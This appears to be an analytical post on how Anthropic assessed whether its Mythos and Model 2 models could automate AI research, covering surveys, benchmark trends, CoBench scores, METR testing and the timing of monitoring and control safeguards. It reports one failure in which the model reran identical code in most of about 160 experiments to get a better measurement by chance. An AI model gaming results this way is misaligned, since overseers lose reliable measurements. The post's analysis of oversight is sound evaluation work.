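In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, this time without a follow-up. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. Together they made up 28% of the group, compared with 31% of the first answers about Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, so the survey doesn't seem very sensitive to differences in ability.

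Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. It supported this judgement with examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran identical code in most of about 160 experiments to get a better measurement by chance. The examples make the judgement easier to understand, but Anthropic selected them, and they don't show how much the model speeds up the work it does well.

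### The trend in capability scores

Anthropic also began tracking the pace of progress directly. It combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for each model, then compares how fast the scores of its best models rose before and after a chosen date. With Mythos Preview, the later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date chosen.

A doubling is inside that range, so the conclusion depended on whether AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It shared some details with outside reviewers but not with the public. It also noted that any help from AI would have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could only speed up the development of its successors. This is a good argument that Mythos Preview did not cause the acceleration,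 but it also means that a trend in released models can show a dangerous acceleration only after the model that caused it has been in use for some time.

Anthropic also made an argument based on productivity. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so the pace of progress rises much less than productivity does. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about a fortyfold increase in productivity, roughly ten times the gain it saw.

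If the pace is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19. The answer depends heavily on this number:

| Power | Pace of progress at 4 times the productivity | Productivity needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | about 40 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | about 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |

If the power were 0.5, the same survey would mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Better evidence about this number, such as from teams that gained staff or computing capacity at different rates, might be more useful than another productivity survey.

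Later models did not continue the acceleration. The September system card puts Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, and Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. The scores fit that conclusion, but the interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, which would make the interval about seven months wide, easily wide enough to hide a recent acceleration.

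### A test made from past problems

Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, resembles real work more closely than the old tasks do. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date. It has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and another model compares its answer with theirs. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably.

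In the August risk report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the internal Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more.

The gap of 22 points is better evidence against full replacement than the survey is. But the 85% is also a judgement, and the test only measures whether a model can find the cause of a known problem, not whether it can choose a good question or recognize that a project is failing. The scores also don't fully match users' experience. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

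METR found a similar gap between well-defined tasks and those requiring judgement when it tested Mythos 5.1 over ten working days. The model was markedly better than Anthropic's public models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR tentatively concluded that the model's strengths were not enough to automate AI research or drastically accelerate it.

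Anthropic should decide now what it will do when a model reaches 85% on CoBench. When models passed the limit of 0.6 on the earlier test, Anthropic stopped relying on that test. If it does the same again, no CoBench score can count as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

### Which decision the evidence could change

The survey on Opus 4.6 could not have changed much. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that the company had already promised to write such a report, to the standard required above the old threshold, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made this promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of capability. Even if all 16 people surveyed had said yes, Anthropic would have had to write the same report.

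Anthropic was also using the model internally before its release. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company would keep Model 2 from the public but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from the public limits misuse by customers but does little to limit a feedback loop inside the company.

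A good test can be worthless if its result arrives too late. The deep test in the running example is worth 5.12 at a 4% chance of danger. If half of the harm comes from internal use before the result arrives, the safeguards can avert only 100 and the test is worth 1.92. If four fifths of the harm comes that early, the test is worth nothing. Testers should therefore finish before staff get broad access to the model, and the testers of Model 2 did not.

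Anthropic's current policy lists measures it plans to complete by the time a model reaches the threshold, including much stronger security against the best-equipped attackers and an "eyes on everything" system that records and analyses all critical AI development. Mowshowitz doubts that these measures would be enough even if Anthropic finished them all. In October, Anthropic completed one of them, an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, which matched or beat the best outside submission in all 24 comparisons. Most of this work probably takes months, so Anthropic would be too late if it started only when a test showed that a model had crossed the threshold.

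A more useful trigger would be a smaller acceleration, such as 1.5 times the pace without AI. With a power of 0.19, research would reach that pace when AI made staff about eight or nine times as productive. If productivity then doubled every three months, Anthropic would have six to seven months before research reached twice the pace without AI. But if the power is 0.3, Mythos Preview had already reached the trigger in April.

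Because that measure is so uncertain, Anthropic also needs a trigger for each model. For example, whenever a new internal model beat the last fully assessed one on CoBench by a set amount, Anthropic could limit the new model to closely monitored projects until testers had finished. This would slow Anthropic's progress, since it considers internal use of its models a key factor in keeping up its current pace. A short restriction with a fixed end would slow progress much less than keeping the model from staff altogether.

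Zinner reports that Anthropic has since declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress. This lets the company start on the safeguards earlier. Another survey about replacing junior researchers is now unlikely to change those safeguards, but a test completed before internal use could still determine how much of the next model's development AI may do without human review.
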